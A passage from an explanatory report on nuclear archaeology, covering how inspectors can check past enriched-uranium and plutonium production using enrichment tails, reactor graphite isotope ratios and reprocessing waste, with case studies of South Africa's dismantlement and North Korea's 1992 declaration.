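A state could falsify an enrichment plant's records to list HEU as reactor fuel, rather than hide the plant's output. Fetter calculates that 1,000 kg of tails at 0.2 percent uranium-235 could be left over from making either 5.5 kg of HEU or 220 kg of fuel enriched to 3 percent. Measuring the uranium-235 in the tails therefore would not show which product the plant had made.

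Fetter's solution is to measure a third isotope, uranium-234, which makes up about 0.005 percent of natural uranium. An enrichment plant is a long chain of stages, each passing slightly lighter uranium up and slightly heavier uranium down. Uranium-235 is three mass units lighter than the main isotope, uranium-238, and uranium-234 is four units lighter, so each stage separates uranium-234 about a third more strongly. Engineers match the uranium-235 content of streams where they meet, but they cannot match both isotopes at once. A longer chain above the feed point carries more uranium-234 upward and returns less to the tails. Making HEU takes a longer chain than making reactor fuel, so the tails from HEU production contain less uranium-234.

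Fetter calculated the uranium-234 content of tails from gaseous diffusion, the process used in the large American plants, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. For tails at 0.2 percent uranium-235, it is 7.19 parts per million if the product was 3 percent fuel and 6.41 if it was 90 percent HEU. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is therefore 278 in the first case and 312 in the second. This 12 percent difference is easy to measure and should be about the same for other enrichment methods, because it depends mainly on the masses of the isotopes.

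The main difficulty is that the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 percent between samples. Inspectors would have to measure the original ore or some of the product, or know that all the feed came from one source. A plant that made HEU and reactor fuel at the same time, as the large American plants did, would leave tails with an intermediate ratio. Inspectors could check whether this ratio fits the plant's records, but other operating histories might fit it just as well. Feed recovered from used reactor fuel adds other isotopes, though Fetter thinks the calculation can handle them if the feed's composition is known.

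A state could also hide the tails, but this would be a big job because, by Fetter's figures, producing each tonne of HEU leaves about 180 tonnes of them. Inspectors can make it harder by dating the tails they see. Uranium-235 slowly decays into protactinium-231, and the amount that has built up indicates when the tails left the plant. The state would therefore have to hide tails produced in the right years to match its false records.

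### Six weapons and the records they left

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then opened its whole programme to inspectors. In the 1980s it had a small arsenal of gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another. All the HEU came from the Y plant, a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria that produced it on and off between January 1978 and February 1990. In February 1990, President F.W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished devices and an incomplete seventh. By September 1991 technicians had removed all the HEU from them and melted it down. By then South Africa had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it sent the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material that October.

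This declaration did not mention the weapons programme, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out. In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it had found apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of the Y plant and a larger plant that made reactor fuel. De Klerk made the programme public on 24 March 1993, the day after his officials finished destroying its technical documents.

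The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors checked the HEU that the Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the Y plant, had supplied to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons. The dismantling records for the HEU parts were detailed enough to compare with the corporation's accounts, and the inspectors concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU it received. For the other components, they compared serial numbers on surviving pieces with the logbooks from each weapon's construction. They also interviewed staff and visited every site they asked to see, including some that were not on South Africa's list.

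South Africa had no record of dismantling its first device, which it had built only for a demonstration test. Staff had also not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal.

This audit could show that all the HEU sent to Armscor had been returned, but not whether the Y plant had made more than South Africa declared. The inspectors therefore examined thousands of operating records and recalculated the plant's daily output over its lifetime. They had to allow for long shutdowns and for chemical losses peculiar to its process. On 9 September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. Its report did not give a margin of error in kilograms, and the discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved.

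### Was the uncertainty 526 kg or less than 25 kg?

There are two very different figures for that margin. The larger comes from a talk that Waldo Stumpf, head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, gave in Washington in July 1993, two months before the IAEA reached its conclusion. Stumpf said that staff had measured the enriched uranium precisely but had paid little attention to the tails. These filled some 600 cylinders, in layers whose assay ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The corporation put the average assay at 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points.

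Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used Stumpf's figures to estimate how much HEU the plant had made. Cochran also learned from other sources that there were 370,643 kg of tails. Two standard deviations, the usual 95 percent range, then come to:

2 × 0.00071 × 370,643 kg = 526 kg of uranium-235

This is the figure Stumpf had given. The abstract of Cochran's paper has 256 kg, apparently a misprint. Cochran's best estimate of the uranium-235 in the HEU was 758 kg, so the true amount could have been anywhere from 232 to 1,284 kg. A balance based on such badly measured tails could hardly have ruled out a hidden stock of several bombs.

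Stumpf said that the gap between the calculated HEU and the HEU on hand was less than a fifth of the 526 kg, which was never an amount of missing uranium. Cochran put the gap at 88 to 105 kg, enough for about two bombs, though the lower figure is a guess based on Stumpf's wording. South Africa said that this uranium-235 was in the tails. That was plausible, because an average tails assay only 0.024 to 0.028 percentage points higher would account for all of it. But Cochran noted that better measurements might just as easily widen the gap, and that only South Africa knew whether it had hidden any HEU.

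The smaller figure comes from the National Research Council, which reports a margin of less than 25 kg, or roughly 5 percent of the declared HEU, and cites a 1995 article in the IAEA's bulletin. This margin is based on the daily production figures, the design of the plant and interviews with its staff, as well as on the tails. The inspectors measured samples of the tails and found substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts had recorded. They had predicted this from their own calculations using the production records, so the result was good evidence for South Africa's explanation.

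The two figures are compatible because the 526 kg reflects only the little that anyone could infer from the tails in July 1993, while the margin of under 25 kg reflects all the evidence the IAEA had gathered. Cochran's paper came out after the IAEA's conclusion but used the July figures, which makes the larger number look more recent than it is.

The smaller margin may not cover everything the Y plant made. If 25 kg is 5 percent, the declared stock was about 500 kg. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the plant produced 993 kg of HEU, much of it well below weapons grade, and that 478 kg went to the weapons programme. The 500 kg figure is much closer to the amount that went to the weapons programme than to the plant's total output. For the weapons programme's material, at least, the margin is reassuring, because the seven weapon cores contained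 385 kg, or about 55 kg each, and 25 kg would not have been enough for another weapon of the same type. It might have been enough for one of a more advanced design.

### Did anyone measure all the tails?

The sources seem to disagree about this as well. The National Research Council wrote in 2005 that the IAEA had measured only samples, because a full assay of the 370 tonnes would have cost more than the extra confidence was worth. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* describes a later, multi-year effort in which inspectors fully measured various forms of waste and only then stated that all the HEU was accounted for. Readers could easily assume that this waste included the tails, because the passage directly follows Cochran's proposal to remeasure them.

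According to Albright, the IAEA and South Africa spent years after 1993 measuring small quantities of HEU in thousands of waste drums, which are separate from the 600 cylinders of tails. Most likely, inspectors sampled the tails in the early 1990s, never assayed them all, and later measured the drums thoroughly. The drums added a relatively small amount to the declared stock.

The first declaration had already needed a larger correction. In 1991 South Africa stated that the Y plant had produced about 921 kg of HEU. Within a few years the total had risen by about 70 kg, as staff found more in scrap, filters and powders and recalculated some of the earlier amounts. The addition contained about 30 kg of uranium-235, so a state that was apparently trying to be honest had left out more than a significant quantity, the IAEA's measure of enough material for a bomb. Much of it was in forms that would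 be hard to use.

The IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. Bookkeeping was one reason for the delay. Another was that a country must also accept wider inspection rights to qualify, which South Africa did in 2002. In 2014, Sokolski wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* that experts were still divided between those who trusted the South African officials and those who worried about the discrepancies.

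### Why the method does not scale to the largest arsenals

South Africa's programme may have been the smallest and shortest ever to produce a nuclear weapon, and all its HEU was available for measurement. The United States has about 500,000 tonnes of depleted uranium in some 60,000 cylinders, and Russia probably has a comparable amount. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the average assay of the American depleted uranium would amount to 50 tonnes of uranium-235, or 2,000 significant quantities.

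The American tails are also very mixed, because they come from making HEU for weapons, submarines and research reactors as well as fuel for power stations, and some of the feed had already been through a reactor. Some of the depleted uranium has gone into tank armour and ammunition. The National Research Council concludes that a full count would be very expensive and probably still too inaccurate to be useful. It suggests a more modest check, in which inspectors pick numbered cylinders at random, date the contents, apply Fetter's isotope test and compare the results with the plant's records. This check could catch a false entry but would not give a total for HEU production.

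Inspectors could also examine the enrichment equipment itself. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) proposes using PTFE, the plastic better known as Teflon, as a record of past enrichment. Alpha particles from uranium damage the plastic and change how it absorbs heat. The researchers could reliably detect the dose expected in equipment that had produced enough material for one weapon. They used deliberately irradiated plastic, so the next step would be to test parts from a plant with a known history. The paper puts the uncertainty in past world production of enriched uranium at plus or minus 120 tonnes, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons, and notes that inspectors have no established forensic method for reducing it. For plutonium, by contrast, they can take samples from the reactors that made it.

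## Estimating past plutonium production from old reactors

Some neutrons in a plutonium-producing reactor permanently change the structure around the fuel. Inspectors can use these changes to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made, even if its logbooks are missing or false. This work is part of nuclear archaeology, which also includes the study of old waste and records. Its best-developed technique is the graphite isotope ratio method, which works on reactors with a core of solid graphite. The Soviet Union made all its weapons plutonium in 13 such reactors. The United States had nine, which made about two-thirds of the plutonium from its production reactors.

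### How graphite records past production

When a nucleus of uranium-238, the main isotope of natural uranium, absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 with a half-life of 24 minutes. The neptunium decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.4 days. The neutrons come from uranium-235 nuclei splitting in the same reactor. By Fetter's round figures, each split releases about 2.4 neutrons, of which one splits another nucleus, about one makes an atom of plutonium, and 0.4 are lost. Plutonium output therefore closely follows energy output, at about one gram per megawatt-day.

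Newly released neutrons move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so the fuel sits in a moderator, a light material that slows them down. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes cores in which up to 2,000 fuel channels, each about six metres long, run through a stack of graphite blocks. Operators replace the uranium rods frequently, but the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life. The total number of neutrons that pass through each square centimetre of graphite over that time is called the fluence. It is proportional to the number of nuclei that have split in the nearby fuel, so it helps estimate how much plutonium the fuel has produced.

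Even highly purified graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium, and neutrons turn some of their isotopes into others. An inspector cannot measure how much of an isotope has gone, because she does not know how much there was at the start. *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* (Reid, Morgan and colleagues, 1999) notes that impurity levels vary from batch to batch and even within a single piece of graphite. However, the ratio between two isotopes of the same element starts at its natural value, because purifying the graphite does not change it, except in very light elements such as lithium.

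Boron is the simplest case. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily, while boron-11 absorbs almost none. Physicists express this readiness as a cross-section, the area that a nucleus in effect presents to passing neutrons. If σ is the cross-section of boron-10 and Φ is the fluence, the number of boron-10 atoms falls from its starting value N₁₀(0) to

N₁₀ = N₁₀(0) × e^(−σΦ)

The number of boron-11 atoms, N₁₁, stays practically the same. Dividing both sides by N₁₁ gives an equation for the ratio R of boron-10 to boron-11, which starts at its natural value R₀:

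R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ), and therefore Φ = ln(R₀/R) / σ

The ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 after irradiation does not depend on how much boron the graphite originally contained. Suppose one piece of graphite starts with 1,000 atoms of boron-11 and 248 of boron-10, and another starts with ten times as many of each. If the same fluence leaves 26 atoms of boron-10 in the first piece, it leaves about 260 in the second, and the ratio is 0.026 in both.

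Gesh works through an example from BEPO, an early British experimental reactor. The natural ratio is 0.248, and a sample from the most heavily irradiated part of the core had a ratio of 0.0261. The cross-section was about 2,830 barns, or 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ cm². The fluence was therefore:

Φ = ln(0.248 / 0.0261) / (2.83 × 10⁻²¹ cm²) = 2.25 / (2.83 × 10⁻²¹ cm²) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per cm²

Gesh also ran a full computer model of the fuel and the surrounding graphite. The model gave about 10²¹ neutrons per cm², which agrees with a separately published figure for the reactor's peak, and about 0.16 grams of plutonium made per centimetre of fuel at that spot.

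The hand calculation is rough, partly because a cross-section depends on the speed of the neutrons and therefore on the temperature of the graphite. Gesh's 2,830 barns is for graphite at about 147°C. *An Approach to Separating Pu, U, and Ti from High-Purity Graphite* (Metzger, Manard and colleagues) lists 3,840 barns for neutrons at room temperature, which would have lowered the answer to 5.9 × 10²⁰.

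A powerful reactor uses up almost all the boron-10 within a few years, after which the boron ratio is no longer useful. Titanium changes much more slowly. Its most common isotope, titanium-48, occasionally absorbs a neutron and becomes titanium-49. With the cross-sections that Metzger and colleagues list, a fluence of 10²² neutrons per cm² uses up only about 8 percent of the titanium-48 but doubles the amount of titanium-49, so the ratio of titanium-48 to titanium-49 falls from its natural value of 13.6 to about 6.3. The same fluence would leave less than a trillionth of the boron-10.

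### From small samples to a whole reactor

Inspectors need samples from many known positions. Commercial machines can enter a fuel channel and cut out plugs of graphite about one centimetre wide and two centimetres long. Laboratory staff clean the plugs, because boron is everywhere in the environment and broken fuel may have left uranium on the channel walls. To measure titanium, they burn away the graphite, dissolve the ash, separate the titanium chemically and count its isotopes in a mass spectrometer. Some instruments can measure boron directly on the surface of a plug.

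A computer model of one fuel channel and the graphite around it then converts each measured ratio into grams of plutonium made per centimetre of fuel. The modeller has to know or assume how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, because plutonium also absorbs neutrons, and long exposure splits some of it and turns some into heavier isotopes. Burnup, the energy drawn from each tonne of fuel, measures this exposure. Two reactors with the same fluence can have made somewhat different amounts of plutonium if one operator changed the fuel more often.

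The samples cover only a few points in the core, so the inspector fits a smooth three-dimensional curve through them, giving most weight to the samples with the smallest errors. The neutron flow is strongest in the centre and falls roughly as a cosine to about a quarter of that at the edges. The inspector then multiplies the core's average plutonium production per centimetre of fuel by the total length of fuel. For example, a reactor with 1,000 channels of six metres each and an average of 5 grams per centimetre would have made 3 tonnes.

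In *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002) calculated that about 30 well-placed samples from a typical production reactor would give a standard error of under 7 percent, even if inspectors knew very little about how the reactor had run and used only one impurity. Reliable information about its operation would reduce the error to about 2.5 percent.

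| Source of error | Operation poorly known | Operation well known |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sections | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Temperature of the graphite | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Burnup of the fuel when removed | 2.2% | 0.62% |
| Enrichment of the fuel | 1.6% | 0.42% |
| Temperature of the coolant | 1.48% | 0.29% |
| Temperature of the fuel | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Combined | 6.46% | 2.55% |

The errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one dominates. When the reactor's operation is well known, nearly all the remaining error comes from the cross-sections, so better laboratory measurements of them would reduce it much more than better reactor records would.

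### Testing the method

The idea goes back to a 1991 report in which the Federation of American Scientists called for research into physical evidence of past production. In 1993 Fetter suggested measuring long-lived radioactive isotopes, such as nickel-59, in the permanent parts of a reactor, and expected an accuracy of about 10 percent. Carbon-14, which seemed an obvious choice in graphite, is hard to interpret because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as from carbon. Eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much carbon-14 as the carbon does, and the amount of nitrogen in the core varies over the reactor's life.

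Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked on the problem from 1992 to 1998 and chose to use ratios of stable isotopes. In 1994 its chemists examined old graphite from the C reactor at the US plutonium site in Hanford, Washington, and the French G-2 reactor at Marcoule. In *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements*, Wood, Gerlach and colleagues (2001) report that they could measure ratios of titanium, calcium, strontium and barium isotopes to about 1 percent or better, and that repeated measurements differed by less than half a percent. The chemical measurements would therefore not be the main source of error, but nobody had yet used the ratios to calculate the output of a whole reactor.

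The full-scale test took place from 1995 to 1997 at Trawsfynydd Unit II in Wales, a graphite-core commercial power reactor that was about to be dismantled. The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied 90 samples along with details of the fuel, the core and the operating history. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that the operator withheld its own plutonium figure until the laboratory had finished. Working mainly from titanium, the laboratory estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 percent. This was within 0.3 percent of the operator's figure, a difference of about 11 kg.

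That result is impressive but partly lucky. If the standard error really was 5.2 percent, an estimate would come that close only about one time in twenty. The test is good evidence that the method works to within its stated margin of about 190 kg, but one test is not enough to establish an accuracy of 0.3 percent. The graphite also contained so little titanium that Wood and colleagues credit the result partly to special statistical corrections for measurement bias. The operator was helpful too, and inspectors in a less willing country might have to accept the wider margins in the left-hand column of the table.

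Reid and colleagues tested uranium as an indicator for reactors that have run only briefly or at low power. Uranium, present in graphite at a few parts per billion, is useful because neutron absorption changes several isotope ratios at once, including those of the plutonium it produces. They irradiated ten samples to different fluences in a research reactor at the University of Missouri. Eight gave ratios close to the predictions, and the other two were apparently contaminated. The team traced stray uranium in the unused graphite to the building where Hanford had stored the graphite. Machining the surfaces had not removed the uranium.

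The chemistry has since improved. Metzger and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee can extract uranium, plutonium and titanium from a single sample of graphite, which makes it easier to check one indicator against another. Their procedure adds at most a nanogram of stray titanium, compared with 4 to 20 nanograms in earlier work on rocks.

### What a 2 percent error means at Hanford

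The National Research Council estimates that the error could be reduced to about 2 percent at best, if physicists measure the cross-sections more accurately. It applies this figure to the nine graphite reactors at Hanford, which it says produced 76.4 tonnes of plutonium, almost certainly a misprint for 67.4. The US Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* gives 67.4 tonnes for Hanford and 36.1 for Savannah River, the other American production site, in South Carolina, with a total of 103.4 for the two. If Hanford had produced 76.4 tonnes, the total would be 112.5, more than the 111.4 tonnes that the department acquired from all sources between 1944 and 1994.

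The calculation with the correct figure is:

0.02 × 67,400 kg = 1,348 kg, and 1,348 kg / 4 kg = 337 warheads

The misprinted total would give 382 warheads. If the 2 percent is one standard error, the 95 percent range is plus or minus 2.7 tonnes, or about 670 warheads. The hidden reserve of 20 warheads in the earlier example contains 80 kg of plutonium, which is 0.12 percent of Hanford's output. The method could expose a state that had concealed several tonnes, but not one that had held back enough for a few dozen warheads.

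The error in the stock of separated plutonium is larger still, because graphite measurements show how much plutonium the reactors made, not how much the chemical plants recovered. Experience at Hanford suggests that recovery varied between about 95 and 99 percent. Wood and colleagues estimate the resulting uncertainty at 1 to 2 percent of production and consider it extremely difficult to reduce. Combining a 2 percent error in production with a 2 percent error in recovery gives a total error of 2.8 percent, or 1.9 tonnes of Hanford plutonium, which is enough for more than 470 warheads.

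Hanford's own records were not much better. Westinghouse Hanford Company's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* reports that files from the department's headquarters raised a preliminary total by about 1.5 tonnes. The two sets of figures differed by slightly more than the graphite method's 2 percent, even though nobody was trying to deceive an inspector.

An inspector should count Hanford's lower-grade plutonium as well as the 54.5 tonnes that was weapon-grade, meaning that it contained little of the isotope plutonium-240. Between 1982 and 1990 the department turned 2.8 tonnes of lower-grade plutonium into weapon-grade by blending it with plutonium that was purer than necessary.

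Without the graphite or good records, an outside estimate can be off by far more than 2 percent. Hanford's B reactor was designed to run at 250 megawatts, but after upgrades in the 1950s it ran at 2,210. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, a full year of operation would yield about 91 kg at the original power and 807 kg at the higher power. Someone who knew only the original design would underestimate the later output by a factor of nearly nine.

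### The Soviet reactors

The method's developers were mainly interested in Russia, where total production was a state secret. The 13 Soviet production reactors (five at Ozersk, five at Seversk and three at Zheleznogorsk) also ran well above their original power. In 1995 the Russian physicist Anatoli Diakov estimated their output at 125 tonnes in one paper and 150 tonnes in another a few weeks later, before settling on the lower figure. Wood and colleagues equate the 25-tonne gap with 3,500 warheads, or about 7 kg each. At 4 kg each, it would be enough for 6,250.

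They argue that measuring all 13 reactors would give a more accurate total than measuring one, because some errors would cancel out. Thirteen independent estimates, each with a standard error of 5 percent, would give a total with a standard error of about 1.4 percent (5 divided by the square root of 13). They concede that the estimates would not be fully independent, since the reactors are similar and the laboratory methods would be the same.

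This qualification may matter more than they suggest. If the cross-section of titanium-48 is wrong, it skews the estimate for every reactor in the same direction. In the right-hand column of the table, cross-sections account for 2.4 of the 2.55 percentage points of error. If those errors were common to all 13 estimates, they would not shrink in the total, which would still be uncertain by about 2.4 percent. For 125 tonnes, that is 3 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 750 warheads. Using several impurities would help, because each has its own cross-sections. Even without that, an error of 3 tonnes would be a great improvement on a gap of 25 tonnes.

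The Soviet reactors pose other problems. Operators lined the fuel channels with replaceable graphite sleeves about a centimetre thick, and a sample from a recent sleeve would make the reactor look much less used than it was. Inspectors can avoid this by cutting several centimetres into the permanent block behind the sleeve. In some reactors, cooling water leaked into the graphite or fuel melted into it. Water can bring in new impurities with natural isotope ratios, which could "reset the meter", as Wood and colleagues put it.

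If a leak had added fresh boron to the BEPO sample, equal to 5 percent of the boron-11 already there, the measured ratio would rise from 0.0261 to about 0.037 and the calculated fluence would fall by 15 percent. Such contamination makes past production look smaller, which is what a cheating state would want. Gesh describes the method as resistant to tampering because only neutrons can change the isotope ratios. That is true of the atoms originally in the graphite, but somebody could add others. A forger would have to add them throughout the core, in proportions that gave the same false result for boron, titanium and uranium. Inspectors who measured several elements at different depths would have a good chance of noticing.

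Russian specialists took the method seriously and called the use of stable isotopes "an elegant solution" at a May 2001 meeting in Moscow. Most of the 47 people who attended came from seven Russian institutes. The participants discussed a trial on the old AM reactor at Obninsk. Wood and colleagues suggested the F reactor at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute as an alternative because it still contained its original fuel, which would let researchers compare the graphite with the plutonium beside it. The National Research Council reported that no joint experiment had received funding as of early 2005.

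### Reactors without graphite

Graphite reactors have also operated in Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Spain and North Korea. *A One-Group Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (Chesson, 2007) lists North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon. Israel, India and Pakistan relied more on heavy-water reactors, as did the United States at Savannah River. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many. Operators can drain and replace it, so inspectors have to look for a record of past plutonium production in something solid.

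Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, propose sampling the calandria, the vessel that holds the heavy water. The tubes that run through it, close to the fuel, are usually made of an aluminium alloy in these reactors. An old sample of reactor-grade aluminium contained 200 parts per million of titanium and 2 of boron, which is ample for measurement. The fluence can be much higher than in graphite reactors and would soon exhaust the boron-10, so isotopes of titanium, nickel, chlorine and calcium are more suitable. But the cross-sections of some of the chlorine and calcium isotopes are poorly known.

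They simulated NRX, a Canadian reactor whose design India copied to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Unlike the graphite method, their procedure gives a separate estimate of the reactor's total plutonium from each fuel channel. An inspector takes several samples along one channel and calculates its average fluence. The simulation then gives the fluence in all the other channels and the total plutonium. In their example, an average of 4 × 10²² neutrons per cm² in one ring of channels corresponds to 264 kg of plutonium over the reactor's life. Samples from a second channel provide another estimate to compare with the first.

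This method requires fewer samples, but the result depends more on the simulation's accuracy. Gasner and Glaser call for a full-scale field test to establish how accurate the method is. If its error matched the 3 to 7 percent they quote for graphite, the error on 264 kg would be 8 to 18 kg, enough for two to four warheads. The method could be far more informative for a country with one or two small reactors than for the United States or Russia.

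*Final Report on Isotope Ratio Techniques for Light Water Reactors* (Gerlach, Gesh and colleagues, 2009) extends the approach to reactors that use ordinary water, again by sampling parts other than the fuel. Errors in the reactor model affect the result more if the only permanent parts, such as the outer pressure vessel, are far from the fuel.

### Plutonium or tritium

Heavy-water reactors in the United States produced tritium as well as plutonium. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of warheads, and the reactors made it by exposing lithium-6 to neutrons. The fluence in the structure could be the same whether the reactor made plutonium or tritium, so Fetter concluded that an inspector could check only whether the declared amounts of both together fit the measured fluence.

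A state could hide plutonium by claiming that its reactors made tritium instead. One neutron makes either one atom of plutonium-239 or one of tritium, but the plutonium atom is about 80 times heavier. Falsely claiming to have made 1 kg of tritium would therefore account for roughly 80 kg of missing plutonium, enough for 20 warheads. The state would not have to show the tritium, because tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and only about 6 percent would be left after 50 years.

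*Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors*, by de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser, attempts to tell plutonium production from tritium production using physical evidence. Inspectors can also ask for records of lithium purchases, target rods and the tritium extraction plant. The problem is smaller in graphite reactors, although those at Hanford also made some tritium.

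### Reactors that are sealed, dismantled or unknown

The isotopes that inspectors measure in graphite are stable or very long-lived, so the evidence does not fade with time, but it can become much harder to reach. By 2002, workers at one Russian reactor had poured a layer of concrete over the top of the graphite, though Wood and colleagues thought inspectors could work around it. The National Research Council warned in 2005 that Russian plans to entomb the closed reactors would make sampling far more difficult and expensive. At Savannah River, workers have filled two of the five reactor buildings with grout, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

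Dismantling a core preserves the isotope ratios in each block, but the record of where each block sat may be lost. A block from the edge of the core may have received only a quarter of the neutrons that a central block did, so an inspector cannot fit a curve to unlabelled blocks. If she assumed that edge blocks came from the centre, she would badly underestimate total plutonium production. A state that wanted to keep the option of a later check could take samples before sealing or dismantling a reactor, record where each came from and store them under joint seal. The 90 Trawsfynydd samples cost only £90,500, but the 1995 estimate for Hanford, where workers would have had to remove metal channel liners, was nearly $1 million.

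Inspectors can sample a reactor while it is still operating. Operators at Hanford and in Britain took several hundred samples from working reactors without affecting safety. An inspector could use such samples to establish how much plutonium a reactor had produced by the date of sampling.

A state's stockpile can also include plutonium made in another country's reactors. Between 1959 and 1980, the United States received 5.4 tonnes of plutonium from Britain, mostly below weapon grade, in exchange for tritium and HEU. An estimate based on samples from every American reactor would omit that plutonium, and one based on samples from the British reactors would overstate how much Britain had kept.

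The most serious limitation is that inspectors can sample only the reactors they know about, so even perfect measurements of every declared reactor would miss plutonium made in a secret one. Pakistan's first production reactor at Khushab has a power of about 50 megawatts. A secret reactor of that size, running 300 days a year, would make about 15 kg of plutonium annually and reach 80 kg in a little over five years.

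## Checking North Korea's plutonium account from its waste

Plutonium production also leaves evidence outside the reactor, because reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, always leaves a little plutonium in the waste. Inspectors used these traces in 1992 to show that North Korea's first declaration was incomplete, but they could not work out how much plutonium it had left out.

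North Korea made its plutonium mainly in a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986 and produces about 25 megawatts of heat. In its declaration of 4 May 1992, it told the IAEA that it had reprocessed fuel from this reactor only once, in 1990. It said it had removed some damaged fuel rods, recovered 84 grams of plutonium from them and left the rest of the first fuel load in place. Albright (1994) estimates in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that recovering 84 grams would have taken only about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods.

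### Why the plutonium and the waste did not match

The share of plutonium-240 rises with burnup because more of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron. Reprocessing does not change the proportions of plutonium's isotopes, so if North Korea had reprocessed fuel only once, the plutonium it presented and the traces in the waste should have contained the same share of plutonium-240. According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, the share was 2.4 percent in the plutonium but about 2.25 percent in the waste. Some of the plutonium in the waste must therefore have come from other fuel with a lower average burnup.

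Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium that matched the waste and more waste that matched the plutonium.

Another measurement contradicted North Korea's claim that it had reprocessed plutonium only once. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two isotopes indicates when the plutonium was last purified. Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. Albright reports that the samples pointed to separate rounds of reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

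North Korea replied that it had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975 from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that the old waste had become mixed with the new. Some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account of how it had run the Yongbyon reactor might explain a few of the discrepancies, but that account could not explain the samples from the glove boxes.

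### Grams or kilograms

A simple calculation shows why the mismatch could not settle the amount. Suppose that the waste is a mixture from two batches of fuel. One is the declared batch, with 2.4 percent plutonium-240, and the other is an undeclared batch with x percent. If both left the same fraction of their plutonium in the waste, then:

undeclared plutonium / declared plutonium = (2.4 − 2.25) / (2.25 − x)

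| Plutonium-240 in the undeclared batch (x) | Ratio of undeclared to declared | Undeclared plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.6 | 50 g |
| 2.2% | 3 | 250 g |
| 2.24% | 15 | 1.3 kg |
| 2.249% | 150 | 12.6 kg |

The inspectors did not know x, because they had only the mixture. Changing x by 0.05 percentage points changes the estimate from a quarter of a kilogram of plutonium to enough for three warheads. The 2.25 percent figure is also approximate.

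The IAEA considered two explanations. If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it admitted, the undeclared plutonium would come to a few tens of grams at most. If it had secretly removed fuel from the larger reactor, the amount could be several kilograms.

Albright estimated the second possibility from the isotopes and the reactor's history. In similar reactors, fuel whose plutonium contains 2.25 to 2.5 percent plutonium-240 has a burnup of about 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, and each tonne holds 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. He estimated the number of tonnes from a 1989 shutdown, which American officials knew had lasted between 70 and 100 days, long enough for North Korea to unload at least half of the reactor's 50 tonnes of fuel. Removing 25 to 50 tonnes would have given North Korea 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, enough for one to three warheads at 4 kg each.

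### The evidence that North Korea withheld

More waste samples might have narrowed this range. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, whereas separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, separating 7 kg would produce about 1,400 cubic metres of waste to hide.

American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores that were missing from the declaration. One was an outdoor site that North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees. Its layout resembled that of a waste store beside a Soviet-supplied reactor in Iraq. The other was a two-storey building near the reprocessing plant. Earlier pictures showed trenches, apparently for pipes, between the building and the plant. Workers had since piled soil around the lower storey, and inspectors who visited in September 1992, before they had seen the pictures,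 noticed no basement. North Korea refused to let them return with sampling equipment and said that both sites were military. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency could confirm neither the correctness nor the completeness of the declaration.

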